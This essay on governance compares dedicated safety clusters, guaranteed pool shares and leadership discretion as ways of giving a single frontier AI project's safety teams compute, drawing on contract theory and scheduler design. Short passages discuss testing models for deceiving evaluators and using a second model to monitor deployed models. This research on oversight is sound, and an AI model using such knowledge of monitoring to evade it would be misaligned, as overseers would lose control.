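# Dedicated safety hardware or guaranteed shares of common compute in a single frontier AI project

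## The choice, and what safety teams need computing for

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models at a given time. Rival companies, mostly in the United States and China, build nearly all of them. Some researchers have proposed, or at least planned for, a centralised project, in which one national or international organisation does all frontier AI development within its territory. Much of its staff would do capability research, which mainly makes models more able. Its safety teams would include an alignment team, which would work on making models behave as their developers intend, and an evaluation team, which would test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as helping with biological weapons or deceiving the testers.

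All of these people need compute, the processing capacity for training and running models, which is usually measured in accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or TPU, built for the arithmetic that AI models need, and a thousand of them working for a day supply 24,000 accelerator-hours. Safety teams and capability researchers want the same chips, so the project has to decide how the safety teams get theirs. It could give them their own machines, promise them a fixed fraction of shared machines, or promise nothing in advance and let its leaders divide the machines as needs arise. Few people have argued this question directly, and most of the evidence comes from competing companies and public computing centres, neither of which is quite like a single project.

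A cluster is a large number of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The network has to be fast because accelerators that train a model together constantly exchange partial results, and a slow link leaves them idle. A scheduler is the program that divides a cluster among the jobs teams submit. It starts each job on free machines or holds it in a queue, following rules that the cluster's administrators write. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough machines can run it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Checkpoints let developers resume after a fault and let evaluators examine a model before its training has finished.

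### What the proposals say about dividing compute

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster and train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat this with each new generation, roughly every one to two years. Chip makers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so that the remaining private and national developers would join to get hardware, without any ban. After training, the partnership would sell or transfer the chips to licensed bodies in the member states. Belfield wants rigorous testing before, during and after each run but does not say how much of the cluster the testers may use. Because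 the partnership would pass on its older chips, anyone who wanted separate safety machines would have to claim part of the newest cluster or persuade the partners to keep some of the old one.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of countries that have considerable AI resources but could not reach the frontier alone. They would pool their computing at a few core facilities. The plan fits the definition of a centralised project only loosely, since the partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers, and its members' own companies would remain free to build on its models. The work would include many small exploratory efforts and a few very large training runs. Some capacity could be combined across borders for the large runs, while other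 jobs ran independently at single sites. Responsible development is one of the partnership's stated goals, but the blueprint reserves no part of the pool for it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) covers safety in much more detail, for a project under the US government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work.) The project would have a safety and alignment team with a sub-team for each line of research, an internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. A board with authority from Congress would approve or forbid each training run at a new scale, so it would control how much compute goes into the largest models. The paper does not cover how the remaining compute would be divided among the teams.

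*An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes dividing the project's compute by geography. Under its draft treaty, members would ban frontier training outside the project, and half of the project's compute would sit on US territory and half on that of the other founding members. The note does not reserve any of it for particular teams.

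The exception is *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European public institution from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. It would commit at least 25 percent of both compute and staff spending to "foundational" programmes, because without a commitment resources "might naturally drift toward quick wins and immediate applications." This is a prediction about an institution that does not exist, but CFG expects drift even in a public body with no shareholders to please. The guaranteed share for safety is less than a quarter, because foundational work includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but also more dependable reasoning and fewer made-up answers, which capability researchers want too.

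If a plan creates safety teams without specifying their computing resources, whoever runs the project decides what they get, and the third option is the default.

### Four kinds of safety work

Most safety research consists of small experiments. A researcher alters one step in a model's training, or looks for the parts of a model that produce some behaviour, then checks the result and tries again. There is always another experiment to run, so demand for computing is steady. Hastings-Woodhouse would add to that demand by funding several lines of research at once, because nobody yet knows which will work, but this would increase the number of jobs more than their size. A day's wait does little harm to this work, but months of short supply do a great deal, and people outside the team may not notice because the rest of the project continues.

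The tests needed before leaders scale up or release a model come in bursts. Hastings-Woodhouse lists three occasions for reporting on a model: a regular date such as the end of a quarter, every increase in effective compute by a set factor, and any sign of an ability on a list drawn up in advance. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.) In their safety frameworks, OpenAI used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. If effective compute grew ten-thousandfold, a factor of two would call for thirteen rounds of tests, a factor of four for six and a factor of six for five.

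Many of these urgent bursts are predictable. The project knows when a quarter ends and roughly when a training run will pass its next threshold, so it can book machines in advance. Only the sudden discovery of a dangerous ability comes without notice. Leaders also have a reason to supply machines for scheduled tests that they lack for small experiments. Under the rules Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, a model can't move to the next stage until its developers have made a case for its safety and a supermajority of the board has approved, so a delayed test also delays the model. The same pressure could lead leaders to shorten the test.

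Large training runs to test safer methods are rare but need a great deal of computing. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and at some point the only way to find out is to train a large one. CFG set aside a category of "scaling programmes" that would include such work. Belfield notes that training the most capable systems takes months and occupies a large fraction of a company's computing. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they warn that their method is unreliable. Even if these figures are far off, a safety team able to do a run of this size on its own machines would in effect own a second frontier cluster.

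Finally, the project has to monitor the models already in use, both inside and outside it. Software does much of this monitoring, often a second model that reviews what the first one does and flags anything that looks wrong. This takes compute constantly, and more of it as use grows. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI sped up the project's research thirtyfold, human review might have to grow thirtyfold or more to keep pace. To the extent that models take over the reviewing, that work will require compute instead of human hours. Interruptions are also more harmful to monitoring than to anything else on the list. If the project reassigns the machines used for monitoring, it must either stop the monitored system or let it run unmonitored.

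An example with invented numbers shows why the mixture is awkward. Suppose a project has 100,000 accelerators and allots a tenth of them to safety, which gives the safety teams 87.6 million accelerator-hours a year. Small experiments occupy 4,000 accelerators all year and monitoring another 1,000. Four rounds of tests each use 20,000 for a week, and one large run uses 40,000 for thirty days. The total is 86 million accelerator-hours, so the allotment is just enough. Yet the teams use only 5,000 machines for most of the year, then need 25,000 in a test week and 45,000 during the large run. A guaranteed tenth of the year's accelerator-hours would cover this programme if the teams could save up unused hours, but a guaranteed tenth of the machines at every moment would not.

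### Four rights

"Having compute" can mean having any of four rights, and arguments about it go wrong when people mean different ones. The first is the right to use machines. The second is the right to refuse when somebody wants to reassign them, which matters most in a shortage, when leaders want to move machines to their most urgent work. The third is the right to obtain the newest weights. Without it, a team may have thousands of idle accelerators and only last year's model to test. The fourth is the right to administer the system, which includes opening accounts, installing software, writing the scheduler's rules and reading the logs. An administrator can see what the evaluators are testing, and can slow a job down without anyone formally deciding to.

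The table compares these rights across the three arrangements. A dedicated cluster here means machines that the safety teams control and others may use only with the teams' consent. The common pool is all the project's machines under one scheduler. A guaranteed share is a fixed fraction of that pool that a team can use whenever it has work.

| Right | Dedicated cluster | Guaranteed share | Leadership discretion |
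|---|---|---|---|
| Use machines | Safety teams, up to the size of the cluster | Safety teams, up to their fraction of the pool | Whichever teams the leaders choose |
| Refuse reassignment | Safety teams | Safety teams, for their fraction, if the rule binds the leaders | Leaders |
| Obtain the newest weights | Leaders, unless a separate rule gives it to the safety teams | Leaders, unless a separate rule gives it to the safety teams | Leaders |
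| Administer the system | Safety teams | The pool's central operators | The pool's central operators |

The row on weights is the same in every column, because neither dedicated machines nor a share of common ones would give a safety team permission to copy a model. Security may make that permission hard to get. Under the Forethought treaty, the project would encrypt its weights and divide them among the nine founding governments, so a safety team might need approval from more than its own director. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes cutting the training data centres off from outside networks, so even a team with permission could not simply download a checkpoint to a cluster elsewhere.

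The first two rights can also be granted separately. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to alignment, which set a quantity but not who could refuse a request to give machines back. The arrangements also differ in how they grow. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year. A dedicated cluster grows only when somebody buys more machines for it.

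### What changes when there is only one project

Today, a safety researcher who cannot get compute can leave for a competitor. The threat of leaving gives researchers some leverage, since the competitor gains what the first company loses. A centralised project would be the only frontier employer in its territory. Its researchers could still move to a university, where they would lack the newest models, or go abroad, if security rules allowed it. The project's leaders could therefore break a promise about compute with less fear of losing staff than company leaders have today.

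Two things soften this. Abecassis and colleagues expect a commitment to responsible development to help attract leading researchers, which suggests that recruits have bargaining power before they join, even if they lose much of it afterwards. Members of an international project can also leave. Belfield expects allies and companies to reach agreements before joining, raise concerns later and withdraw if they are unhappy. A member government could make safety compute one of its terms. Staff inside the project would have to rely on complaints. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel through which technical staff could dispute a decision, with a panel to settle it. The channel is meant for concerns about unsafe development, which would presumably include a team's lack of machines to finish its tests.

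A single project also has no competitor inside its territory pushing it to move quickly. Belfield thinks this would help safety, because a partnership with a clear lead could take the time to test its systems properly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons for doubt. Teams within the project might race one another, and safety can benefit from rivalry because competitors scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A single project would also leave fewer outside experts able to expose bad practice, presumably including a failure to give the safety team enough computing.

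A single project would still have foreign rivals. Forethought find it unclear whether centralisation would make the race between the United States and China more or less intense. Combining all Western compute might lengthen the American lead, but China might centralise in response, and slowing down would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, describes a US national project as a race from the start and lists keeping the lead first among its difficulties. Deadlines could also come from inside the project. If the partners decide on each new cluster only after judging the last one a success, as Belfield suggests, then every year or two the project's leaders will badly want a good model to show them. Computing shortages seem likely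 under either kind of pressure, and they would come when the newest model most needs testing.

The claimants on a centralised project's compute might be different, however. Gan divides a company's compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers, using illustrative shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. A company that wants more compute for safety can take it from customers without changing its research schedule. A centralised project might have few customers of its own, since one option Belfield considers is to hand finished models to licensed bodies that would serve users from their own machines. Extra safety compute would then have to come almost entirely from capability research. In Gan's example, the pace of research varies with the square root of its compute, so losing a tenth of that compute would slow it by about 5 percent.

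## The case for safety teams controlling their own clusters

Capability researchers will want the safety teams' machines most just before a deadline, and the case for separate clusters starts from the risk that even a well-meaning leader will then hand them over.

### Why a sincere leader takes machines back

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it will later want to depart from it, even though their aims are the same and they have learned nothing new. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen to a government that wants only the public good and knows exactly what its policies will do. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, but if houses do go up, it will want to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then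 builds the levees. If people had believed that the government would refuse to build levees, they would not have built there.

Safety researchers planning a year's work also have to guess what their leaders will do later. Suppose a project leader promises a team 10,000 accelerators for next year. To use them well, the team must spend this year hiring, writing software and designing experiments that only make sense at that scale. It could instead spend this year on small projects. Next year a deadline arrives, and the leader could use the accelerators to finish a new model on time. The values in this example are invented, and they are the leader's own, so this leader cares about safety. Finishing the model on time is worth 7. The full safety programme is worth 10, but only 4 if the team prepares it and then loses the accelerators. Small projects are worth 3 with the accelerators and 1 without.

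| What the team did in the first year | Leader leaves the machines | Leader takes the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared the large programme | 10 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| Chose small projects | 3 | 1 + 7 = 8 |

The leader gains by taking the machines, whatever the team has done. The team would rather do small projects than prepare a programme it can't run, so it chooses small projects. The leader ends up with 8, but would have got 10 if it had been unable to take the machines.

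The result depends on how much meeting the deadline is worth. If it is worth less than 6, the leader keeps the promise voluntarily, because taking the machines would destroy safety results worth 6. Between 6 and 9, the leader would break the promise if free to do so, but would be better off if unable to break it. Above 9, the leader does better by making no promise. The argument therefore supports protecting the machines against ordinary deadlines, but not against those worth more than 9.

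In Kydland and Prescott's general two-period version, welfare S depends on the policies π₁ and π₂ and on people's decisions x₁ and x₂, and x₁ depends on the π₂ that people expect. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled, and so leaves out the term (∂x₁/∂π₂)(∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁). The first factor is how strongly early decisions respond to expected policy, and the second is how much those decisions affect welfare. If either is zero, deciding late does not reduce welfare.

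That condition matters for compute because, if a safety team would do the same work whatever it expected, the leader would be right, by their own valuation, to take its machines for a valuable enough deadline, and protecting them would only get in the way. The argument is weaker for small experiments, which need little preparation, and stronger for large training runs that test safer methods and for researchers deciding whether to join the project.

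Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, though not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". They wanted the rules to be slow to change and simple enough that any departure would be obvious. Congress, for instance, might pass rules that took effect only after two years. In a project whose compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, compute would grow sixteenfold in that time. A shorter delay could work, since it only has to outlast the deadline that gives the leader a reason to change the rule. Kydland and Prescott also allowed quicker changes in emergencies, but a leader who is short of machines will be inclined to call the shortage an emergency.

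A binding rule that gave the safety team a tenth of a common pool would solve the leader's problem as well as separate machines would, provided someone could write a rule that covered every case.

### The cases a rule leaves open

A guaranteed share of common compute would be hard to define completely. Suppose the safety teams have a right to a tenth of the pool, and a network fault halves the speed of their jobs for a month. Do they get the lost time back? When chips arrive that are three times as fast, is their share a tenth of the chips or of the processing capacity? If a capability team retrains the main model to refuse dangerous requests, does that run count against the safety share? In a common pool, the central operators or the leaders above them will decide these questions.

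Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on this problem. A contract can't list every right, and whoever owns the asset makes the decisions it leaves out. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a number of copies and then finds that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to have one. They also argue that an owner can't commit to intervening only selectively, because nobody could specify the powers in question beforehand. A leader's promise to leave safety jobs alone except when it really matters has the same weakness.

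*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset, and uses the example of a yacht to show how ownership affects people who own nothing. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that one rich customer would value at 240, but no long-term contract is possible. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef can expect half, or 120, so learning is worthwhile, as it is if the chef owns the yacht.

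A safety researcher deciding whether to spend a year building tools for large experiments is in much the same position as the chef. Each official whose consent the researcher will later need makes that year of work less worth doing. Staff in a single project would bargain more over priority and credit than over money, so the exact fractions mean little here, but the same incentive still applies.

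Giving control to one party weakens the other's reason to prepare, so the theory implies that control should go to the party whose preparation matters more, which isn't always the user. Hart writes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that it is sometimes best for one owner to hold all the control rights and sometimes best to split them. In a centralised project, the theory favours giving the safety team control of machines for work that takes it months to prepare. The case is much weaker for machines that any team could use at a day's notice.

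The theory also concerns separate firms, whose property the courts protect. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticizes the theory for assuming that control rights are perfectly enforced, although assets have many attributes and other people can capture some of them. In the same way, leaders could leave the safety team every chip in its cluster but take the electricity, the network bandwidth or the technicians' time.

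### Evaluators who depend on the people they check

The evaluation team has a further reason to want its own machines. Its findings can stop the developers' work, and developers who control the cluster can delay or reduce testing without refusing it outright. If a round of tests needs 20,000 accelerators for a week and the developers offer 5,000, the tests will take four weeks. The evaluators must then either hold up the model for three extra weeks and take the blame, or drop three-quarters of the tests.

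*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence among the outside organisations that now test companies' models, which rely on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The paper calls for auditors to have enough compute to run their tests, verify the results and repeat them. It also calls for test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare its models for them. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. It says regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety.

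Secrecy of that kind is difficult in a common pool, because the pool's operators can read the logs. Secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer that its operator can't read, might eventually make such secrecy possible on shared machines. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production use. Until enclaves work for frontier models, separate machines are the simpler way to keep tests private.

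Regulators already accept that people who manage risk need compute. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give those people computational resources, staff, money and information. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes a heading for adequate evaluation resources in its template for companies' safety frameworks. But if developers decide what is adequate, evaluators must still request resources from the people whose work they check.

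Full independence would require more than a safety cluster, though. Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to give credible assurance, even if they are somewhat separate from the product teams. An evaluation team with its own cluster would still have its salaries and promotions decided inside the project. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, supplemented by outside assessors where appropriate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Outside evaluators can also be short of compute, and a French government institute has published advice, which UK AISI summarises, on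 what to test first when time, compute and access are limited. Still, internal evaluators will probably see a model earliest, and having their own cluster removes one possible source of delay.

### What control would have to include

Hart and Moore extend the yacht story by dividing the yacht into a galley and a hull, which are useless without each other. If the chef owns one and the skipper owns the other, each needs the other's agreement, and the customer needs agreement from both. If either of them owns both parts, fewer people can block the work. A safety cluster has at least six parts like this, and leaders who kept any one of them could make the rest much less useful.

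| Part | What the safety teams would need | What leaders could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Named accelerators, with their own network and storage | Swap in slower machines or crowd the network |
| Power | A reserved supply of electricity and cooling | Slow the cluster when the site runs short |
| Staff | Technicians whom the safety teams hire and manage | Reassign the people who keep it running |
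| Administrator credentials | Sole authority to open accounts, schedule jobs and read logs | Watch the tests or delay them |
| Renewal budget | Money for new chips, tied to the project's total hardware spending | Let the cluster age until it can't run new models |
| Weights | A copy of every checkpoint as soon as the project saves it | Leave the team with an old model to test |

The project should copy each new checkpoint's weights to the safety cluster automatically. If someone has to approve each copy, the safety team must again request access, whereas with automatic copying, leaders would have to intervene to withhold a checkpoint. If security rules forbid moving weights off-site, the safety cluster would have to be on the same site.

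All this is expensive. The cluster would sit partly idle between rounds of tests, and the safety teams would have to run a data centre as well as do research. They would also need enough machines for the work they most want to protect. In the earlier example, controlling 10,000 machines would protect the small experiments and the monitoring, but the large training run would still depend on the leaders.

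### Whether leaders could override it anyway

The main objection is that these arrangements would exist inside one organisation, where a director who can dismiss the head of safety can order that person's successor to hand over the cluster. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (McCallum, 1995) makes the same point about governments that try to cure time inconsistency by giving monetary policy to an independent central bank. Delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break its own promises is also tempted to rewrite its contract with the bank.

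Supporters of separate clusters can reply that seizing a cluster is much more conspicuous than depriving a team in a common pool. In a pool, leaders need only leave a request unanswered or let a job slip down the queue, and there may be no record of a decision. To seize a cluster, they must issue an order, change the credentials and stop jobs in front of the people running them. The project's charter could also require a board vote. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and argue that effective control depends on who has the information. The director would keep the right to decide, but the cluster's staff would know what was running and what an interruption would destroy.

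Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) answered McCallum similarly in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*. They argued that political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a delegation, reduce the gain from it, or prevent it altogether, and gave the European Central Bank as an example. An international AI project could provide for its safety cluster in its founding treaty, and a national project could do so in a statute.

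The earlier payoffs give a rough idea of how much protection such a penalty provides. Suppose seizing the cluster lowers the leader's payoff by 3, through resignations and angry partner governments. If the team has prepared the large programme, the leader now takes the machines only when the deadline is worth more than 9, which is also the point above which the leader would have done better to promise nothing. If the deadline is worth 15, perhaps because a foreign rival is close behind, the leader accepts the loss and takes them. Bilbiie (2006) reached a harsher conclusion in two common models of monetary policy, where penalties for reappointing the central banker solve the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the bank's contract.

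The record of central banks is more encouraging than that theorem. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* mentions studies from several countries that found lower average inflation where central banks were more independent. It also says inflation is likely to be lowest where the government sets the bank's goal and the bank controls its own instruments. By analogy, a project's board would decide what the safety teams must find out and leave them to run the machines. But these are correlations, and a country that dislikes inflation may both create an independent bank and keep prices stable by other means. Markets and the press also watch central banks. If the leaders of a secret AI project seized the safety teams' cluster, perhaps only the board and some of the staff would learn of it, and the leaders would face few consequences unless those people had the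 power to act.

Visibility does not protect a safety cluster from neglect. If leaders skip a purchase of new chips or leave technicians' posts empty, they seize nothing, but within a few hardware generations the cluster would be too old to be useful. The renewal budget therefore needs as much legal protection as the machines. A common pool could also make refusals visible by logging every request and sending the log to the board. Visibility is thus a strong reason to prefer separate clusters to leaving everything to the leaders' discretion, but a much weaker reason to prefer them to a guaranteed share with good records.

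## The case for a guaranteed share of a common pool

Under a guaranteed share, other teams can use the safety teams' fraction of the machines when the safety teams don't need it, and the scheduler takes the machines back when they do. If the administrators have set up the scheduler correctly, safety research gets nearly as much protection as a separate cluster would give it, and few chips sit idle.

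### How a scheduler honours a guarantee

Kueue is an open-source program that adds queues and quotas to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An administrator guarantees each team a quota of each resource and groups teams so that they can borrow one another's unused quota. The *Cluster Queue* page of Kueue's documentation gives the example of two teams with quotas of 9 and 12 processors. While the second team is idle, the first can use all 21. Once the second team has jobs waiting, Kueue starts those before any new job that would put the first team over its quota. Administrators can also limit how much a team borrows or lends.

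Putting the owner's jobs first doesn't help if borrowers' jobs already fill the machines. According to an early design note for Kueue, the owner then had to wait for those jobs to finish, and the wait was "generally unbounded". The remedy was preemption, which has three settings for reclaiming machines from other teams. Under "Never", the default, the owner still waits. Under "LowerPriority", the owner's job can stop borrowers' jobs of lower priority, and under "Any" it can stop them regardless of priority. The safety teams need "Any", because under "LowerPriority" leaders could keep them waiting without changing their quota, by giving every training job a higher priority than any safety test.

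Slurm, a scheduler common in supercomputing centres, offers a looser kind of sharing. Its *Multifactor Priority Plugin* describes "fair-share", which compares a team's promised portion of the machine with its recent use and moves teams that have had too little up the queue. Fair-share only orders waiting jobs and sets no fixed allotment, so a team at the head of the queue could still wait weeks for a training run to end unless preemption is also on. By default, Slurm halves the weight of past use every seven days. After four weeks, an hour of use counts for a sixteenth of its original weight, so a team that has been idle for three months gets hardly more priority than one that has been idle for one month. A project that tests its models every quarter would want a much longer half-life.

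### One urgent test, from submission to start

*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, uses Kueue on its clusters. Teams with critical work have reserved queues, which can't borrow from other queues. A default queue has a small quota and borrows whatever the reserved queues leave idle. Anyone who uses it must accept interruptions.

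Suppose a centralised project with 100,000 accelerators copies this arrangement (the numbers are invented). A training run has 80,000 reserved and is using all of them. The safety teams have 10,000 reserved but are using only 5,000, for small experiments and monitoring. The default queue has a quota of 10,000 but is running short capability experiments on 15,000, including the 5,000 that the safety teams aren't using. No accelerators are free when an evaluator sees signs of a dangerous ability in a new checkpoint and submits a test that needs 4,000.

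1. Kueue holds the test and adds up the safety teams' use. With the test they would have 9,000 accelerators, which is within their quota, so the test can take machines back from borrowers.
2. Kueue lists the jobs it could stop. According to Kueue's *Preemption*, jobs from borrowing queues come first, then those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently. The training run is safe because its queue hasn't borrowed anything.
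3. Kueue works down the list until it has found 4,000 accelerators. It then goes back up the list and spares any job whose machines it turns out not to need.
4. It stops the remaining jobs and attaches a record to each one, identifying the job that displaced it.
5. When enough quota is free, Kueue admits the test and Kubernetes assigns it to particular machines. The interrupted experiments return to the queue and can later resume from their last checkpoints.

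At Runway, a reserved job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start after preemption begins, partly because the stopped jobs need time to shut down. Slurm lets administrators set a grace period for this, though the default is zero. A half-hour delay matters little to a day-long test but would matter a great deal to monitoring, so the project should set a lending limit that keeps some machines free for monitoring.

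In this example, lending would work badly if the training run itself had borrowed the 5,000 idle accelerators. The run is a single job, so Kueue would have to stop it on all 85,000 accelerators to recover 4,000. If the run had last saved its progress an hour earlier and took half an hour to restart, the project would lose 127,500 accelerator-hours, more than the 96,000 that a day-long test would use. The run also couldn't resume at its old size until the test ended. Leaders would be strongly tempted to cancel the test. Kafonek and Dorsey mention that Kueue is gaining support for jobs that can shrink while they run, but this feature was still maturing in April 2026. Until it is reliable, the simplest precaution is to bar large training runs from borrowing accelerators reserved for safety work.

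The guarantee also covers only the quota. If the test had needed 8,000 accelerators, the safety teams would have exceeded their quota of 10,000, and the test could have started at once only if they stopped some of their own lower-priority experiments. An urgent evaluation would then take accelerators from the alignment team, which is a reason to give the two teams separate quotas. For scheduled rounds of tests that exceed the quota, the project can reserve machines in advance, and Slurm processes jobs with advance reservations before it applies ordinary priority.

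### Sharing more than accelerators

Jobs also need memory, storage and network capacity, and a shortage of any of these can hold up a team that has plenty of accelerators. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for dividing several resources at once. A team's dominant resource is the one where it holds the largest fraction of the pool's total, and that fraction is its dominant share. Whenever machines are free, the scheduler starts a task for the team with the smallest dominant share.

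Ghodsi and colleagues give an example of a pool with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Suppose an evaluation team's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and a capability team's tasks each need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. An evaluation task takes 1/9 of the processors but 2/9 of the memory, so memory is that team's dominant resource. A capability task takes 1/3 of the processors, so processors are the capability team's dominant resource. If the teams run x and y tasks respectively, their shares of their dominant resources are equal when 2x/9 = y/3, and the processors run out when x + 3y = 9. The solution is x = 3 and y = 2, which gives each team two-thirds of its dominant resource.

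If the project had split the pool into two equal clusters, each would have had 4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes of memory. The evaluation team could then have run 2.25 tasks and the capability team 1.5, counting fractions of a task. Each team can run a third more tasks in the common pool because the two teams need different mixes of processors and memory.

Pooling can leave a team worse off, depending on how the pool is divided. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a rule that equalises each team's total across all resources. In a pool of 70 processors and 70 gigabytes, that rule can give one team 43 percent of each, when half the pool would have served it better. Dominant resource fairness avoids this by giving each of n teams at least 1/n of at least one resource, unless it wants less. Under this rule, teams also gain nothing by exaggerating their needs. When a search company gave dedicated machines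 to users who kept them busy, for example 80 percent of the time, some users ran pointless loops to avoid losing the machines. Safety teams might do the same if they had to justify a separate cluster by how busy it was.

Even under this rule, a team can end up running fewer tasks when the pool grows. If the memory in the example doubled to 36 gigabytes, the evaluation team could run 4.5 tasks, but the capability team would fall from 2 to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can prevent such losses while also keeping the 1/n guarantee and wasting nothing. A safety team could lose capacity in the same way, but it would never get less than an equal split would have given it. If teams are entitled to unequal shares, the project could weight them accordingly.

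### What the safety teams gain

The most obvious gain is that safety teams can use other teams' idle machines. Runway raised its GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points by lending out reserved GPUs. In a frontier project, the surplus would probably be largest just after a big training run ended, and the safety teams might fit in a large run of their own before the next one began. They couldn't plan on it, though, because the owners can reclaim the machines at any time and there is nothing to borrow in a shortage. Borrowed machines suit small experiments that save their progress often.

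The safety teams would also use the same chips and software as the developers. On a separate cluster, they might have to adapt each new model before testing it, and their results might not hold for the version the project runs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for regulating American companies, raises the related concern that safety experiments may be less relevant if they leave out the developers' production code.

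A share can grow with the project, as it does in Gan's model, but Kueue records a quota as a quantity, so keeping a tenth of a growing pool for the safety teams requires someone to raise their quota whenever new machines arrive. Kueue also sets quotas separately for each type of chip, and a team can borrow only the types listed in its own queue. If administrators add a new type and leave it out of the safety queue, the safety teams can't use those chips even when they are idle. The project's rules should therefore give the safety teams their fraction of every type of chip, and a program should recalculate their quotas whenever the pool changes.

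### How large a share, and of what

Several proposals specify a minimum share for safety. Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend, for example, at least 25 percent of their compute on safety research and 70 percent on serving customers, which would leave 5 percent for capability research. The main aim of this requirement is to slow the development of more capable models while companies continue to earn money.

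ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would tie the share to capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable a model is, and the post puts the strongest public model at the time of the costliest AI attack so far at 169. Companies would commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time models reached 205, and more after that. The percentage comes from nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. For the threshold, ptd compares that attack, which did $3–6 billion of damage, with the Chernobyl disaster, at $700 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Thirty-six points would then multiply the damage about 150 times, to roughly the scale of Chernobyl.

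As ptd admits, this is heavily simplified. A reactor's safety systems are also more like monitoring than research, so their cost is a poor guide to how much safety research an AI developer needs. None of these figures is based on an estimate of the compute needed to make a model safe.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, would limit capability research instead. In its example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of compute. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. A limit like this doesn't guarantee safety researchers any compute, since a company could give all the freed compute to customers. It would protect safety researchers better in a centralised project with few customers, where the freed compute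 would have few other uses.

These proposals all address companies, and their percentages would mean something different in a single project. The third that Bengio and colleagues propose is a share of research budgets. If compute followed the budget, a company with Gan's illustrative split would have to raise safety from 5 to about 18 percent of its total compute. In a project with no customers, all compute would go to research, so safety would get a third of the total. The AI Futures Project's figure is harder to apply, because copying the number would give safety 25 percent, while keeping the 25-to-5 ratio of safety to capability research would give it 83 percent. Keeping the ratio in Larsen and Dean's example would give safety 37 percent. A charter that promised safety "a quarter of compute" would therefore need to define which compute counts toward the total. CFG's 25 percent for foundational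 work avoids this problem because CFG wrote it for a single body.

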